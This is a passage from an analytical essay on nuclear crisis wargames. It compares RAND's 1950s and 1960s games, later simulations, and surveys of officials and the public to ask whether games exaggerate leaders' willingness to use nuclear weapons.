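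### The social scientists' game

RAND's social scientists thought the mathematicians' game left out most of what mattered in politics. Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and others designed a replacement and played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two rounds lasted a few days each and were mainly tests of the design. The third took four weeks, and a dozen RAND staff members spent about half their time on it. In the fourth, thirteen people played almost full time for a month, including three senior officers from the State Department.

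Teams of regional experts played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. A team made a move by giving the referees a dated, written decision. The referees could ask why the team had chosen it and what the team expected to happen, and then decided whether the government could really have acted that way. They also decided who found out about the move, and could leak part of it or pass on false information.

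A separate group, called Nature, added events that no government controls, such as famines, inventions, popular unrest and the deaths of important people. Players could consult economists and physicists, including the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Goldhamer wanted the game to go slowly so that players would argue about each decision.

The Soviet and European teams had to do what they thought their governments would do. The American team could follow whatever strategy it thought best, even if it broke with the administration's policy or would have been unpopular at home.

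In the fourth round, the Soviet team modernised its forces but otherwise pursued a peaceful foreign policy. This caused trouble in NATO, because the European players did not want to spend heavily on defence until somebody convinced them that the weapons and tactics made sense. They were also increasingly aware of how many people an atomic war in Europe would kill. The American players spent much of the game frustrated with France, whose government kept changing.

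W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, wrote in 1958 that the players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom became as cautious as the officials they had criticised. After playing the United States in a later version at MIT, a graduate student who was a staunch Democrat exclaimed that they sympathised for the first time with John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state.

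### Was it realism?

Emery argues by elimination. Neither game's records contain explicit moral arguments, so such arguments can't explain the difference. Fear of retaliation should have restrained both groups, but only one held back. He concludes that the social scientists' realistic game engaged the players' emotions, making them feel the weight of their decisions and consider the people who would die, while the mathematicians' game, which dealt in percentages, did not. Emery draws on David Hume, who held that concern for others depends on emotion, and on Aristotle, who thought that good judgment depends on the details of the particular case.

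Davison's report supports this view because it compares the same people inside and outside the game. MIT, which adopted the social scientists' model, also provides some evidence. Of 77 players there, 64.9 percent described their emotional involvement as extreme or intense.

This argument is weak because it assumes that both groups had the same reason to fear retaliation. If the 1955 figures are typical, the mathematicians' players knew roughly how much they would lose to retaliation and could reduce that loss by striking first. The social scientists' players did not know what would follow a nuclear strike, because the referees would decide. In the inequality for Pauly's five explanations, the mathematicians had made the loss from retaliation ($L$) smaller and more certain. Players who cared only about their own side could therefore have behaved differently in the two games, even if their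 emotions were the same.

The social scientists' players may also have had little reason to consider nuclear use, since the Soviet team launched no invasion, at least in the fourth round. The referees could reject moves that a real government would not have been free to make. They would probably have made an American player who opened with hydrogen bombs, as in the mathematicians' game, write a different move.

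The two groups of players also differed. The mathematicians' game had only one political scientist, who complained that it allowed no real political action, while the social scientists' game had regional experts and diplomats. The mathematicians were still testing whether their rules worked, and people who test rules often push them to the limit, a possibility Emery mentions. The social scientists' players had a different purpose. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) lists the benefits of such games as education, trying out strategies before they are used in reality, and finding problems for further research. A player who has come to learn about diplomacy is less likely to start a war to see what happens.

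The number of games is also very small. The two mathematicians' games whose endings Emery describes both went nuclear, and none of the social scientists' four did. If these were the only games and the rules made no difference, the chance that the two nuclear games would both be the mathematicians' is 1 in 15. Any further games that the mathematicians played without nuclear use would weaken the contrast.

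Realism did not prevent nuclear use in later games. Proud Prophet used actual war plans and involved a serving defense secretary, and BETA involved officials. Some of the MIT players whom Emery quotes in support of his argument crossed the nuclear threshold and regretted it, so their emotional involvement did not stop them.

Realism may still have contributed to restraint at RAND, but the two games differed in so many ways that their results can't show how much. This was partly a result of the social scientists' approach. Robert Specht, a RAND mathematician, had pointed out that a realistic game soon becomes too complex to repeat, while an easily repeated one is too simple. Shubik and Brewer (1971) noted in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* that rigid rules also normally kept players from exploring options the designers had left out.

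### Three crises in Europe

RAND's next crisis games provide better evidence of how a game's structure can push players to escalate, because the researchers looked for such effects. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three games about European crises set between 1966 and 1969. The researchers changed the format each time to correct faults in the previous game.

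| Game | Playing time | How the teams worked |
|---|---|---|
| North Flank | Two afternoons | Five players per team, who revealed their plans to the other side in open discussion |
| Central Front | Five mornings | Both teams met at once, and each captain had to get a single decision from the team |
| South Flank | Two weeks | Teams met on alternate mornings, and Blue had separate political and military sections |

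In all three, the United States was weaker than the Soviet Union on the ground but had publicly promised to defend the area. Each side could survive a first strike and still do unacceptable damage to the other. The players could escalate as far as general war.

Averch and Lavin report that players escalated in all three games, and that Blue moved from small steps to large increases in violence. They don't say how far each game went or whether anyone used nuclear weapons, because they left the results to later reports. They thought a real crisis might escalate more slowly, because governments have more diplomatic options at each level of violence. But they did not assume it would stop at a lower level, because both superpowers had so much prestige at stake in Europe.

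#### From small steps to large jumps

Blue's players disagreed about escalation more than about anything else. Some favoured what Averch and Lavin call continuous escalation, in which a side always takes the smallest possible step beyond what it is already doing. This tests the opponent's intentions at a fairly low level of violence, keeps other options open and gives the opponent more chances to back down. Other players objected that small steps are predictable and that Red, with its local advantage, could match each one. They preferred "quantum" escalation, jumps so large that Red could not calculate the risk of going on.

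The Blue teams decided to escalate in small steps at first and in large jumps if those failed. Red then matched Blue's small steps, which was its easiest policy because it had already changed the status quo and only had to resist Blue's attempts to restore it. Red did not have to predict Blue's behaviour, and it could tell the world that Blue was the aggressor. After a few exchanges, Blue's players decided that more low-level pressure was pointless and made a large jump without testing Red's intentions further.

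Blue teams may have given up too early. Red was usually willing to settle for small gains, and seemed ready to calm the crisis or withdraw once it was clear that Blue would accept very heavy losses. But Blue could not tell by watching whether a Red team was about to stop or would never stop, because both kinds of team matched Blue's last step.

In the games, the teams could communicate only through formal notes and "hot-line" messages, which Control screened. Ambassadors could not talk privately, and neither side could send an unofficial envoy whose words it could later deny, although both would be possible in a real crisis. Because players had so little chance to find out what a note meant, they tended to read one that came without a military move as a sign of weakness. Attempts to calm the crisis also looked weak, and a team that waited often lost options it wanted to keep. Firm notes and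 military moves, however, convinced the other side that the sender was willing to escalate. Both teams therefore had a reason to act forcefully and few ways to keep the other side from reading too much into their actions.

Averch and Lavin thought the players matched each other's moves more often than governments had in real crises. They pointed out that the Soviet Union could have answered the American blockade of Cuba by putting pressure on West Berlin, but did not. They knew of no crisis in which the Soviet Union had persisted as long as their Red teams did, though they did not rule out that it might in future. They suggested that later Red teams include specialists on the Soviet Union.

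#### The way out

Neither side had an easy way to end the conflict in the North Flank and Central Front games. Red had seized territory or tried to change the legal status of Berlin, so any arrangement that let it save face would probably have let it keep something. Blue feared that Red would use a ceasefire to consolidate its gains, so it wanted the previous situation restored before it would negotiate.

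In the South Flank game, where Red was exploiting a quarrel between two smaller countries, Blue offered to use its influence with one country to get Red something it wanted if Red would restrain the countries it had been helping. The crisis escalated anyway, and Blue's political section decided that any gesture to save Red's face would only make Blue look weak.

Control also prolonged this crisis. When Blue wrote to an important third country, Control, which played that country, did not reply and told Red that the country's loyalty was wavering. Red then told Control that it was willing to accept Blue's terms. Control changed the third country's behaviour to keep the exercise going, so any later escalation came after Red had been ready to give in.

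Averch and Lavin did not think the lack of face-saving offers was necessarily a flaw in the games, since governments rarely made such offers publicly in real crises. They cited the Cuban missile crisis, where the United States seemed to have given the Soviet Union a choice and no graceful way out. But President Kennedy had privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, and his brother Robert had told the Soviet ambassador in person. Neither government disclosed this at the time. Players in RAND's games could not have made such an offer because they had no private channel.

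### Why do scenarios reach nuclear use when real crises do not?

Jeffrey Michaels raises a broader version of this problem in *Politically Unthinkable*. Governments with nuclear weapons have been through dozens of wars and crises since 1945 without using them, yet nuclear use is common in scenarios. He argues that scenario writers want to study what to do after a leader has decided to use nuclear weapons, so they assume the decision without explaining it.

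His main example is a Cold War scenario in which the Soviet Union destroys America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack and then threatens its cities. Critics replied that American submarines would survive and that Soviet leaders could not count on a president holding back after millions of deaths. Very few people on either side asked what Soviet leaders would want badly enough to take this risk. A 1982 draft briefing for President Reagan said there was no way to predict how such an attack might come about.

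Michaels proposes four political requirements for a believable scenario. It should show why nuclear weapons would achieve the leader's political aims better than the alternatives, and what extreme circumstances ended the long record of non-use. It should also identify who has the authority to order the strike and when they decide, and show that they understand how much the strike would change international politics.

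Some of the games meet these requirements better than others. In Proud Prophet, a defense secretary gave the order at an identifiable moment, to stop an armoured breakthrough. The Taiwan games had a clear military motive but no national leader who really had to decide. In the mathematicians' game at RAND, the use of hydrogen bombs to open one round would probably fail all four requirements.

Michaels also presents evidence that designers had to work hard to get players near nuclear war. Schelling, who ran games about Berlin during the 1961 crisis, recalled that it was difficult even to keep a simulated crisis going because the players' actions tended to calm it. Carl Kaysen, who played in one of the games, described a scenario in which East Berliners rebelled and West German police rushed to help them. He remembered that the players "damped it down" whatever Schelling fed into the game. The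 strategist William Kaufmann recalled that none of the allied participants in Schelling's Berlin games was ever willing to do anything.

According to Michaels, when players did use nuclear weapons, they often did so because the designers had stretched the scenario to suit their clients. He cites Harvey DeWeerd, who played on the Western European team in the social scientists' game and later wrote the scenarios for North Flank and South Flank. In *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction* (1973), DeWeerd complained that defence researchers usually wrote a scenario for a specific crisis or war that the user had chosen. He wanted them to imagine several possible futures first and then write a range of scenarios to fit each one.

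Sometimes designers openly build escalation into a game. *Designing A Strange Game* (Worman, Frelinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a RAND game set in a future where the taboo against nuclear use has already broken down. Its purpose is to teach players how deterrence might work during a nuclear war.

Herman Kahn answered criticism of this kind by describing how he once asked colleagues to write a scenario for the outbreak of the First World War, and they found the real events too implausible. Michaels accepts that unlikely wars happen, but replies that policy has to start from how governments have behaved, and that anyone who predicts a departure from that record should explain it. This seems a fair demand to make of a single scenario.

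It is less clear that the contrast between scenarios and history shows that games exaggerate, because people write scenarios about the situations that worry them most, while most real crises are much milder. The proper comparison is with cases in which a nuclear power was losing something it considered vital. Michaels mentions a few that come close to this. Israel's defence minister reportedly considered a nuclear demonstration in 1973 because he feared that the country would be overrun, and Russia has suffered hundreds of thousands of casualties in Ukraine without using nuclear weapons. These cases are evidence of restraint, but they are few, and none closely matches the position of the China teams whose army was stranded on Taiwan.

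Schelling's Berlin games and BETA also show how much escalation depends on the opening situation. The game Kaysen described began with an uprising in the Soviet half of the city, and Blue could stay out of it. In BETA, Blue had already lost West Berlin.

### The design features that matter

When designers include a nuclear strike in a list of moves, no player has to come up with the idea or explain why it belongs there. The mathematicians went further and told players the consequences of a strike in advance. In the social scientists' game, a player had to write out the decision, give reasons if the referees asked, and persuade them that a real government could do it. Reddie and Goldblum's survey also suggests that longer lists of nuclear options matter, but their game does not.

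Dean Rusk, secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War, wrote that a nuclear option occasionally appeared on lists of possible actions, and that researchers who came across these lists exaggerated their importance. A player in a short game may take such a list more seriously than an official would, because it contains everything the designers thought worth doing. Listing more non-nuclear moves should discourage escalation. Averch and Lavin expected escalation to slow down if players had more diplomatic options at each level of violence.

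Averch and Lavin suggested letting members of the Red and Blue teams meet directly while Control listened. This would have helped Blue find out whether Red was about to stop, but it might not have been enough, because Blue rejected any settlement that left Red with a gain. Players need a way out of the conflict that both sides can accept, like the phased withdrawal in some of the Taiwan games.

**The role assigned.** The social scientists' rules allowed a player to act either as an ideally intelligent leader would or as the real leader probably would. A decision to use or withhold nuclear weapons shows what the player thinks is wise in the first case, but predicts what someone else would do in the second. Designers can also narrow a role, as they did for the commanders in the Taiwan games.

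The effect of putting political leaders above the military, as designers did for Blue in the South Flank game, is less clear. Averch and Lavin preferred this arrangement to the earlier ones, but they don't report that it made Blue more cautious. Blue's political section spent a lot of time discussing how to make Red believe that Blue might act irrationally.

Control, the team that runs the game, can advance the clock, invent losses, silence an ally or block a settlement. It has a practical reason to do so, because a crisis that ends on the first morning wastes the participants' time. Control intervened in this way in both POLEX II and the South Flank game. But pressure does not always lead to escalation. Schelling pushed his Berlin players and they still calmed the crisis, which makes their restraint more convincing than that of players who were not pushed.

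The control team can also reduce escalation, for instance by ruling that a government would never make a certain move. A simple count of games with and without nuclear use doesn't show these interventions.

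## Do officials and experts behave differently from students and the public?

Pauly chose to study policymakers because, as he argued in his Belfer Center seminar, the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The restraint he found might therefore be limited to policymakers. Surveys of ordinary Americans seem to support this, since more than half of respondents in some of them approve of a nuclear strike.

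### The Stanford students

According to Ludvik, Pauly found that his players were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s. Players used nuclear weapons in two of Pauly's 26 games, but Ludvik gives no comparable figure for the students and does not say how similar the games were, so the size of the gap is unclear.

The comparison between students and officials depends on how similar their scenarios were. If the Stanford scenarios brought players closer to war than weak tests such as POLEX I did, the students would have looked more aggressive even with the same attitudes as the officials. The senior group was also mixed, because it included the academics from the MIT games.

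Undergraduates are younger than officials and know less about nuclear weapons. They also don't have to work the next morning with the people who heard them propose a nuclear strike, a prospect that worried some of Pauly's players.

### What the American public tells pollsters

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. They were much more willing to use one when it was better than a conventional weapon at destroying an important target. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) describes the two scenarios: the discovery of an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria, and retaliation against al-Qaeda.

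In one version of the Syrian scenario, a nuclear strike was twice as likely as a conventional one to destroy the laboratory, but would kill about 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms and Love the Bomb* reports that 39 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike and 52 percent would approve of it if they learned of it afterwards.

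In July 2015 Sagan and Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans a choice that resembled Truman's in 1945. In the scenario, the United States was at war with Iran and could either invade, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city. One version of the survey put the civilian deaths at 100,000 and another at two million. In a talk covered by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan said that 60 percent approved of the strike in the first version and almost 60 percent in the second. Fewer people preferred the strike, about 56 percent in the first version and 48 percent in the second, according to Scientific American.

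The share of respondents who prefer a strike is a better figure to compare with wargame results than the share who approve of one, because players have to choose, while a respondent who approves may only be supporting a decision the president has already made. The surveys and the games also involved different situations. Neither al-Qaeda nor Iran in the survey could retaliate with nuclear weapons, while most of the crises that worried Cold War planners involved the Soviet Union or its allies. In terms of the inequality for Pauly's five explanations, the survey scenarios had a chance of retaliation ($p$) close to zero and a large gain from a strike ($M$). Officials, too, might have been more willing to use nuclear weapons under those conditions.

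The public and the officials gave partly different reasons for restraint. Press and colleagues found that Americans who opposed nuclear use did so mainly because they feared a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Pauly found that reason in only one game. But both groups paid close attention to whether the weapon would work, so they differed less in their reasons than in their apparent willingness to use it.

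#### How easily the answers change

Survey answers also vary a great deal with what respondents read. In the Iran scenario, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reduced support for bombing a city by reminding respondents of the ethical and legal norms against targeting civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells reduced support for nuclear use by vividly describing the aftermath of a blast. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that Sagan and Valentino also found Americans' attitudes can shift with the arguments they encounter in press reports. A team that argues for several hours will probably hear some of these points from its members, while a survey respondent sees them only if the researcher includes them.

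*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes an opposite effect, in which a clearly worse option makes a normally unacceptable one look attractive. The invasion in the Iran survey may have done this to some extent. The article also reports that people who support punitive policies at home, such as the death penalty, tend to be more supportive of using nuclear weapons. Two groups could therefore differ because of their members' views on punishment, regardless of their training.

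In a survey by the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst, 83 percent of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area populated by civilians. That is hard to reconcile with the Iran result, unless many people abandon this principle when a particular case threatens American soldiers. Among active-duty personnel and veterans, 83 percent gave the same answer. Similar shares of the general public (56 percent) and the military-trained sample (55 percent) wanted far stricter conditions for any nuclear launch. Military training alone seems to make little difference to these general views, though few veterans have ever advised anyone on nuclear strikes.

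### When officials fill in the questionnaire

Press and colleagues suggested that elites might not differ dramatically from the general public. Later surveys that put similar questions to both groups found significant gaps, according to *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025). One of them, a 2024 study of British members of parliament and citizens, found strong aversion among the MPs even when a nuclear strike had major military advantages.

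Smetana and Onderco (2022), in *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons*, surveyed 2,020 German citizens and 101 members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. They asked about nuclear sharing, the NATO practice of stationing American nuclear weapons in allied countries, rather than about a decision to launch. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that elites and the public differ partly because most people rarely think about nuclear weapons and partly because they know little about them. He tested this explanation with parallel surveys of the two groups.

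Smetana, Sukin and colleagues gave their own scenarios to 103 British members of parliament and to 420 American and 406 British government employees in policy roles. Each respondent played the national security adviser to the president or prime minister. In the main scenario, Iran ignores a nuclear threat and attacks bases with chemical weapons, killing at least 4,700 of the respondent's own troops and 6,100 local civilians. The leader can reply with a few nuclear missiles, which have a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical stockpile, or with many conventional ones, which have a moderate chance and cause less collateral damage. The researchers varied only an opinion poll, in which 81 percent of the public either supported or opposed a nuclear response.

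| Respondents likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran | Public opposes it | Public supports it |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% |
| UK members of parliament | 19% | 35% |

These officials were much more willing to use nuclear weapons than the Cold War games would suggest. With public support, American government employees came close to the 60 percent support for nuclear use that Sagan reported among the public in a different Iran scenario. Most of them were probably far less senior than the players in the SIGMA games, since the researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants. The members of parliament were the most cautious, but this doesn't show that caution grows with seniority. Only about fifty of them saw each poll, so the seven-point gap between them and the British employees could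 easily be chance.

Respondents were more willing to advise nuclear use in another scenario, where North Korea had already fired two nuclear missiles at an aircraft carrier group and the port of Busan. The poll made a difference of only 9 to 11 points in that scenario. Several teams in the Taiwan and Baltic games were also ready to respond to nuclear use with nuclear weapons.

### Fifteen minutes as president

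Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual reality simulation, to study how people decide under more time pressure than a questionnaire imposes. A single participant plays the president of the United States, and early-warning systems report missiles heading for the country. The president has 15 minutes to respond. The participant can choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World* from IFSH, the German peace research institute where Kütt works.

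The two researchers collected data from Princeton students and from policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They also took the simulation to Capitol Hill, where members of Congress from both parties and more than 30 senior staff tried it, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*.

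American policy assumes that a president facing a launch decision under a deadline will weigh the costs and benefits of each option. Weiner and Kütt concluded from one experiment and two controlled observations that it is doubtful any president would do this, according to an announcement of their seminar by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. If they are right, a list of reasons like Pauly's describes how officials think when they have days to argue, and may not apply to a decision made under a deadline.

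The simulation in *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) is useful for comparing students with professionals, because participants in both groups faced the same warning, alone and with the same deadline. It is a much poorer guide to first use, because the enemy appears to have fired already and the fear of provoking an attack no longer restrains anyone. Weiner and Kütt have deposited transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards, so other researchers can compare the two groups' reasoning much as Pauly compared reasons in his files.

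### Expertise, responsibility or discussion?

An official in a crisis game knows more than a typical survey respondent, has responsibility for a government's decision within the game, and must defend a choice in front of colleagues. Any of these could produce caution. Let $u(e,r,d)$ be the share of people who choose nuclear use, where $e$ is 1 for experts, $r$ is 1 for people who play a decision-maker, and $d$ is 1 for people who decide after a group discussion. Each is 0 otherwise. Comparing a Cold War game with an opinion poll then gives

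$$u(1,1,1) - u(0,0,0)$$

and nobody can tell from this difference which of the three mattered, even if the scenarios were identical. To measure the effect of expertise, a researcher has to compare $u(1,r,d)$ with $u(0,r,d)$, which means changing who takes part and keeping the role and the format the same.

| Comparison | What differs | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Cold War games and public surveys | Expertise, role, discussion and scenario | None of the three separately |
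| Pauly's players and Stanford students | Expertise, age, career and perhaps scenario | Expertise, if the games matched |
| Logan's elite and public surveys | Expertise | Expertise, in private answers |
| Students and professionals in the Nuclear Biscuit | Expertise and age | Expertise, under a deadline |
| RAND players inside and outside the game | Role and discussion | Both together |

Smetana and colleagues also ran a paired experiment on the American and British publics, partly to see whether ordinary people would "think as elites" when asked to imagine the same crises. Because both groups take the same role, the design can test the effect of expertise. The researchers expected the opinion poll to sway the public more than the officials, who would have more considerations to weigh against it.

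The main evidence that playing a role matters is W. P. Davison's report that RAND players became more cautious once they had a government to run. Their expertise was the same outside the game, so it can't explain the change. But the report is one observer's impression, and the players had also begun to argue with one another, which might explain their caution. Being asked to imagine a role seems to have much less effect. A third or more of the American employees were likely to advise a nuclear strike even when asked to imagine being the national security adviser, perhaps because they had no colleagues to persuade and would not face the consequences in a later move.

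The effect of group discussion is the hardest of the three to isolate. Reddie and Goldblum compared a game with a survey, but SIGNAL's three players were rivals who made their own decisions, so the comparison is little evidence of how a cabinet would decide. The cyber game that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with 580 players comes closer, since its players answered individually after their teams had written a plan. A better test would ask each player for a private choice both before and after the discussion, with some players making their second choice without any discussion. If discussion produced restraint, the players who took part in it would move away from nuclear use and the others would not.

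Discussion won't necessarily lead to restraint, since a forceful advocate of nuclear use could sway a group just as the civilian swayed the other deputies in the Baltic game. According to Deccan Herald's *Nuclear war could end the world, but what if it's all in our heads?*, an American president would probably consult the defense secretary and military leaders, but decides alone and can ignore their advice.

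### Whose record is it?

Most of the archival evidence concerns American men of one period. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, the RAND staff of the 1950s were mostly men, with notable exceptions such as the strategist Roberta Wohlstetter. Smetana and colleagues found no consistent link between gender or age and their respondents' answers, which is some reason to think a mixed group would have behaved much the same. But age in a 2024 survey is a poor substitute for generation, because no respondent of working age today lived through the Second World War, as many people at RAND did.

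Players from other countries appear in the Cold War record mostly as guests, such as the allied participants in Schelling's Berlin games. Surveys suggest that nationality affects willingness to use nuclear weapons. In the Iran scenario, British government employees were less willing than American ones to advise a nuclear strike, whichever poll they saw. Smetana and colleagues offer possible reasons, including Britain's stronger taboo, smaller arsenal and less hostile relationship with Iran. They also cite a study by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino that found lower support for nuclear use among the British public than in the United States, France and Israel.

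The evidence from Russia comes from surveys of citizens. In *From Moscow with a Mushroom Cloud?*, Smetana and Onderco gave a representative sample of Russians a scenario in which their government considers a limited nuclear strike during a war with NATO in the Baltics. *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, from Peace Research Center Prague, reports that they repeated the research after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and found that public opinion had stayed stable. Researchers have also surveyed the Chinese public. These surveys can't show what a general in Moscow or Beijing would advise, and American experts played the Chinese commanders in the Taiwan games.

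Smetana and colleagues surveyed only outsiders, from Britain and the United States, about a nuclear conflict between India and Pakistan. Respondents read that Pakistan had dropped four tactical nuclear bombs on Indian barracks in Kashmir. When a poll showed that the Indian public supported a nuclear reply, 82 percent of the American employees thought the Indian prime minister would probably prefer one, and 61 percent still thought so when the public was opposed. Respondents also tended to expect their own leader to be more aggressive than they would recommend. In the Iran scenario where the public opposed a nuclear strike, 34 percent of the American employees were likely to advise one, but 48 percent thought the president was likely to want one. If wargame players make the same kind of guess, Americans on a Red team may use nuclear weapons more readily than the officials they are imitating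 would.

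## How artificial are the games, and which way does that bias them?

Almost everything in a wargame is a substitute for something real. An American may play a Russian general, a designer invents the crisis, Control stands in for most of the world, and nobody dies. In 1964 Robert Levine, William Jones and Thomas Schelling argued at RAND about whether anyone could learn about real crises from such games.

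### The argument at RAND

According to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), the three men circulated drafts through RAND's internal mail. Levine thought the issues were still relevant decades later and republished the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991). Both sides knew the method first-hand. Jones had designed the procedures for the North Flank, Central Front and South Flank games, and Averch and Lavin list Levine as a participant in at least one of them.

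Levine thought researchers should stop using crisis games for research. He argued that players who spend days in one scenario may come to see it as probable when it is only plausible, because crises that nobody played feel less real. He called the scenarios "ersatz history" and the players "ersatz people", who don't share the characteristics of the leaders they play. He doubted that such games could generate worthwhile hypotheses. He also expected some readers to mistake game results for confirmed conclusions about policy if a report's wording allowed it.

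Schelling replied that a game needs at least two sides that make their decisions separately, neither knowing everything the other is planning. Bluffs, misread signals and failed threats arise only between people in that position, so one analyst can't produce them alone. He compared an analyst who writes both sides of a crisis to an artist who has hidden a face in a picture. The artist can't stop seeing the face, so he has to show the picture to somebody else to learn how hard the face is to find.

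BETA supports Schelling, since an analyst working alone could easily have missed that Blue and Control would classify the same submarines differently. His argument is a reason to use games to discover how a war might start, but it gives no reason to think that players cross the nuclear threshold as readily as real leaders would.

Jones answered the charge of ersatz history by arguing that a designer could start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment, because disputes such as those between Israel and its neighbours, or between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, would probably still exist in 1970. He didn't claim that games were a perfect guide to the forces a country would need, but he could think of worse ones, such as preparing to fight the last war again.

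### What later work has answered

MIT collected evidence on Levine's first worry within months. Barringer and Whaley asked people about imaginary events and found no significant difference between those who had played the relevant game and everyone else. They concluded that playing a game does not narrow a person's view of a similar crisis.

Their figures don't support such a firm conclusion. All eight people who had played the Angolan game thought that such a civil war would set off a chain reaction across Africa, as it had in their game, compared with 34 of the 62 others. Barringer and Whaley used a chi-square test, which measures how far a table of answers departs from what chance would produce, and reported a value of 5.41 and a probability of 15 percent. That probability is right for a table with three degrees of freedom, meaning three cells that can vary independently. A table of two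 groups and two answers has only one, so the correct probability is about 2 percent.

In the Israeli game, five of seven players expected the United States to act alone on Israel's behalf while also going to the United Nations, which is apparently what had happened in play. Only 13 of the 56 others expected this. By contrast, all the players in the Iranian game thought its outcome unlikely in reality. These groups are tiny, and some players were regional experts who may have held their opinions before they played. Even so, the survey supports Levine's worry more than its conclusion suggests.

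Mandel (1977), in *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises*, provides some evidence on ersatz people. He directed a CIA game about islands that both China and Vietnam claimed, then ran more tightly controlled student versions at Yale. Expert and non-expert students produced similar results, which resembled those of professional games at MIT and RAND. However, Mandel studied how teams made decisions and saw their opponents, whereas Pauly found that students and officials differed over nuclear use. Mandel also compared stand-ins only with other stand-ins, since none of his players were Chinese or Vietnamese leaders.

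Researchers have made the most progress with repeatability. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a RAND game designed to be recorded and run again with a key variable changed. Later experiments with many teams went much further, making it harder to dismiss a result as one group's accident. But the cyber experiment, the largest with whole teams, had no opposing team, so by Schelling's definition it was not a game, and it could not produce the misunderstandings that he thought games were for.

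*Beyond the Black Box* (1987), a thesis on strategic wargames, accepts that a game is invented history and proposes studying it as historians study real events. Pauly took much the same approach. Studied this way, a single game can show why a team acted as it did, but not how often other teams would do the same.

There is still a danger that officials will read too much into a game, though LeMay and Bundy gave the SIGMA games too little weight.

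### Which consequences are real?

The inequality for Pauly's five explanations helps to show how artificiality might change a decision. Let $k$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to consequences that exist only in the game. Two consequences are real. $Q$ is the player's satisfaction from winning or from seeing what happens, and $C$ is the cost of being known among colleagues as the person who proposed a nuclear strike. The player then strikes if

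$$k(M - pL - P - R - E) + Q - C > 0$$

If $Q$ and $C$ are both zero, $k$ makes no difference. A player who gives imaginary deaths and imaginary defeat half their real weight makes the same choice as one who gives both full weight. The bias comes from $Q$ and $C$, and it grows as $k$ shrinks. This assumes that players discount everything equally. Someone who cares little about losing a province on a map may still hate to order a nuclear strike, even a pretend one. For that person $E$ keeps its full weight, which biases the game toward caution.

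| Feature of the games | Likely effect on nuclear use | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Players lose nothing real | More | Players' reports about themselves |
| Colleagues watch and take notes | Less | Remarks in Cold War records |
| Time is short and diplomacy thin | More | RAND's comparison of its games with real crises |
| Some players refuse in advance | Less | Recollections of people who ran or studied games |
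| Sponsors choose the crisis | Either | Descriptions of the scenarios |
| Archives hold only some records | Unknown | Argument only |

#### Players with nothing to lose

Barringer and Whaley asked players whether they had behaved as they would normally have expected to. Of the 79 who answered, 25 thought they had acted more aggressively, 10 less aggressively, and 44 saw no difference. On risk, 25 thought they had been more willing to take chances, 9 less willing, and 43 saw no difference. If players who noticed a change had been equally likely to change in either direction, splits this uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time or less. Few respondents thought the lack of real penalties had spoiled the atmosphere of a crisis, but Barringer and Whaley suspected that the lack of penalties might have made players take more risks.

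This is the best direct evidence that games bias players toward nuclear use, but it is limited. Acting aggressively can mean many things far short of a nuclear strike, and neither of the games in which Pauly found nuclear use belonged to the MIT series. Some respondents were also recalling games from several years earlier. Mandel cites the survey among studies that he thinks often misuse participants' reactions, partly because people tend to give the answers they think a researcher wants.

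Players care about what happens in a good game. According to World Politics Review's *Teaching Crisis Decision-Making Through Simulations*, Peter Perla and Ed McGrady think that winning and losing matter enough to players to make their decisions more realistic. At MIT, players cared partly because of rivalry. Of 76 players, 21 said competition between the teams had drawn them in, and 27 thought one team generally won. Only 10 thought real international politics was zero-sum. A player who wants to win may be more willing to use nuclear weapons than a minister would be, particularly if the rules award points and set no special penalty for a nuclear strike, as in SIGNAL.

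#### An audience of colleagues

One MIT player described his peers working "under strong competitive and professional pressure to perform well". Several others suggested that senior staff could observe games to assess candidates for policy jobs. Players who see a game as a test of their professional judgment have a reason to avoid proposals that look reckless, and Pauly found some who did not want to be the one to raise the nuclear option.

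Pressure from colleagues may work in the other direction if they admire toughness. In RAND's Central Front game, a member of Control sat with each team throughout and recorded its arguments, including rejected minority views, yet both teams escalated. Real leaders also have colleagues and note-takers, and much more to lose from a reputation for recklessness, so an audience may make a game more like a cabinet meeting. No one seems to have run the same nuclear game with and without observers.

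#### Short games and simple governments

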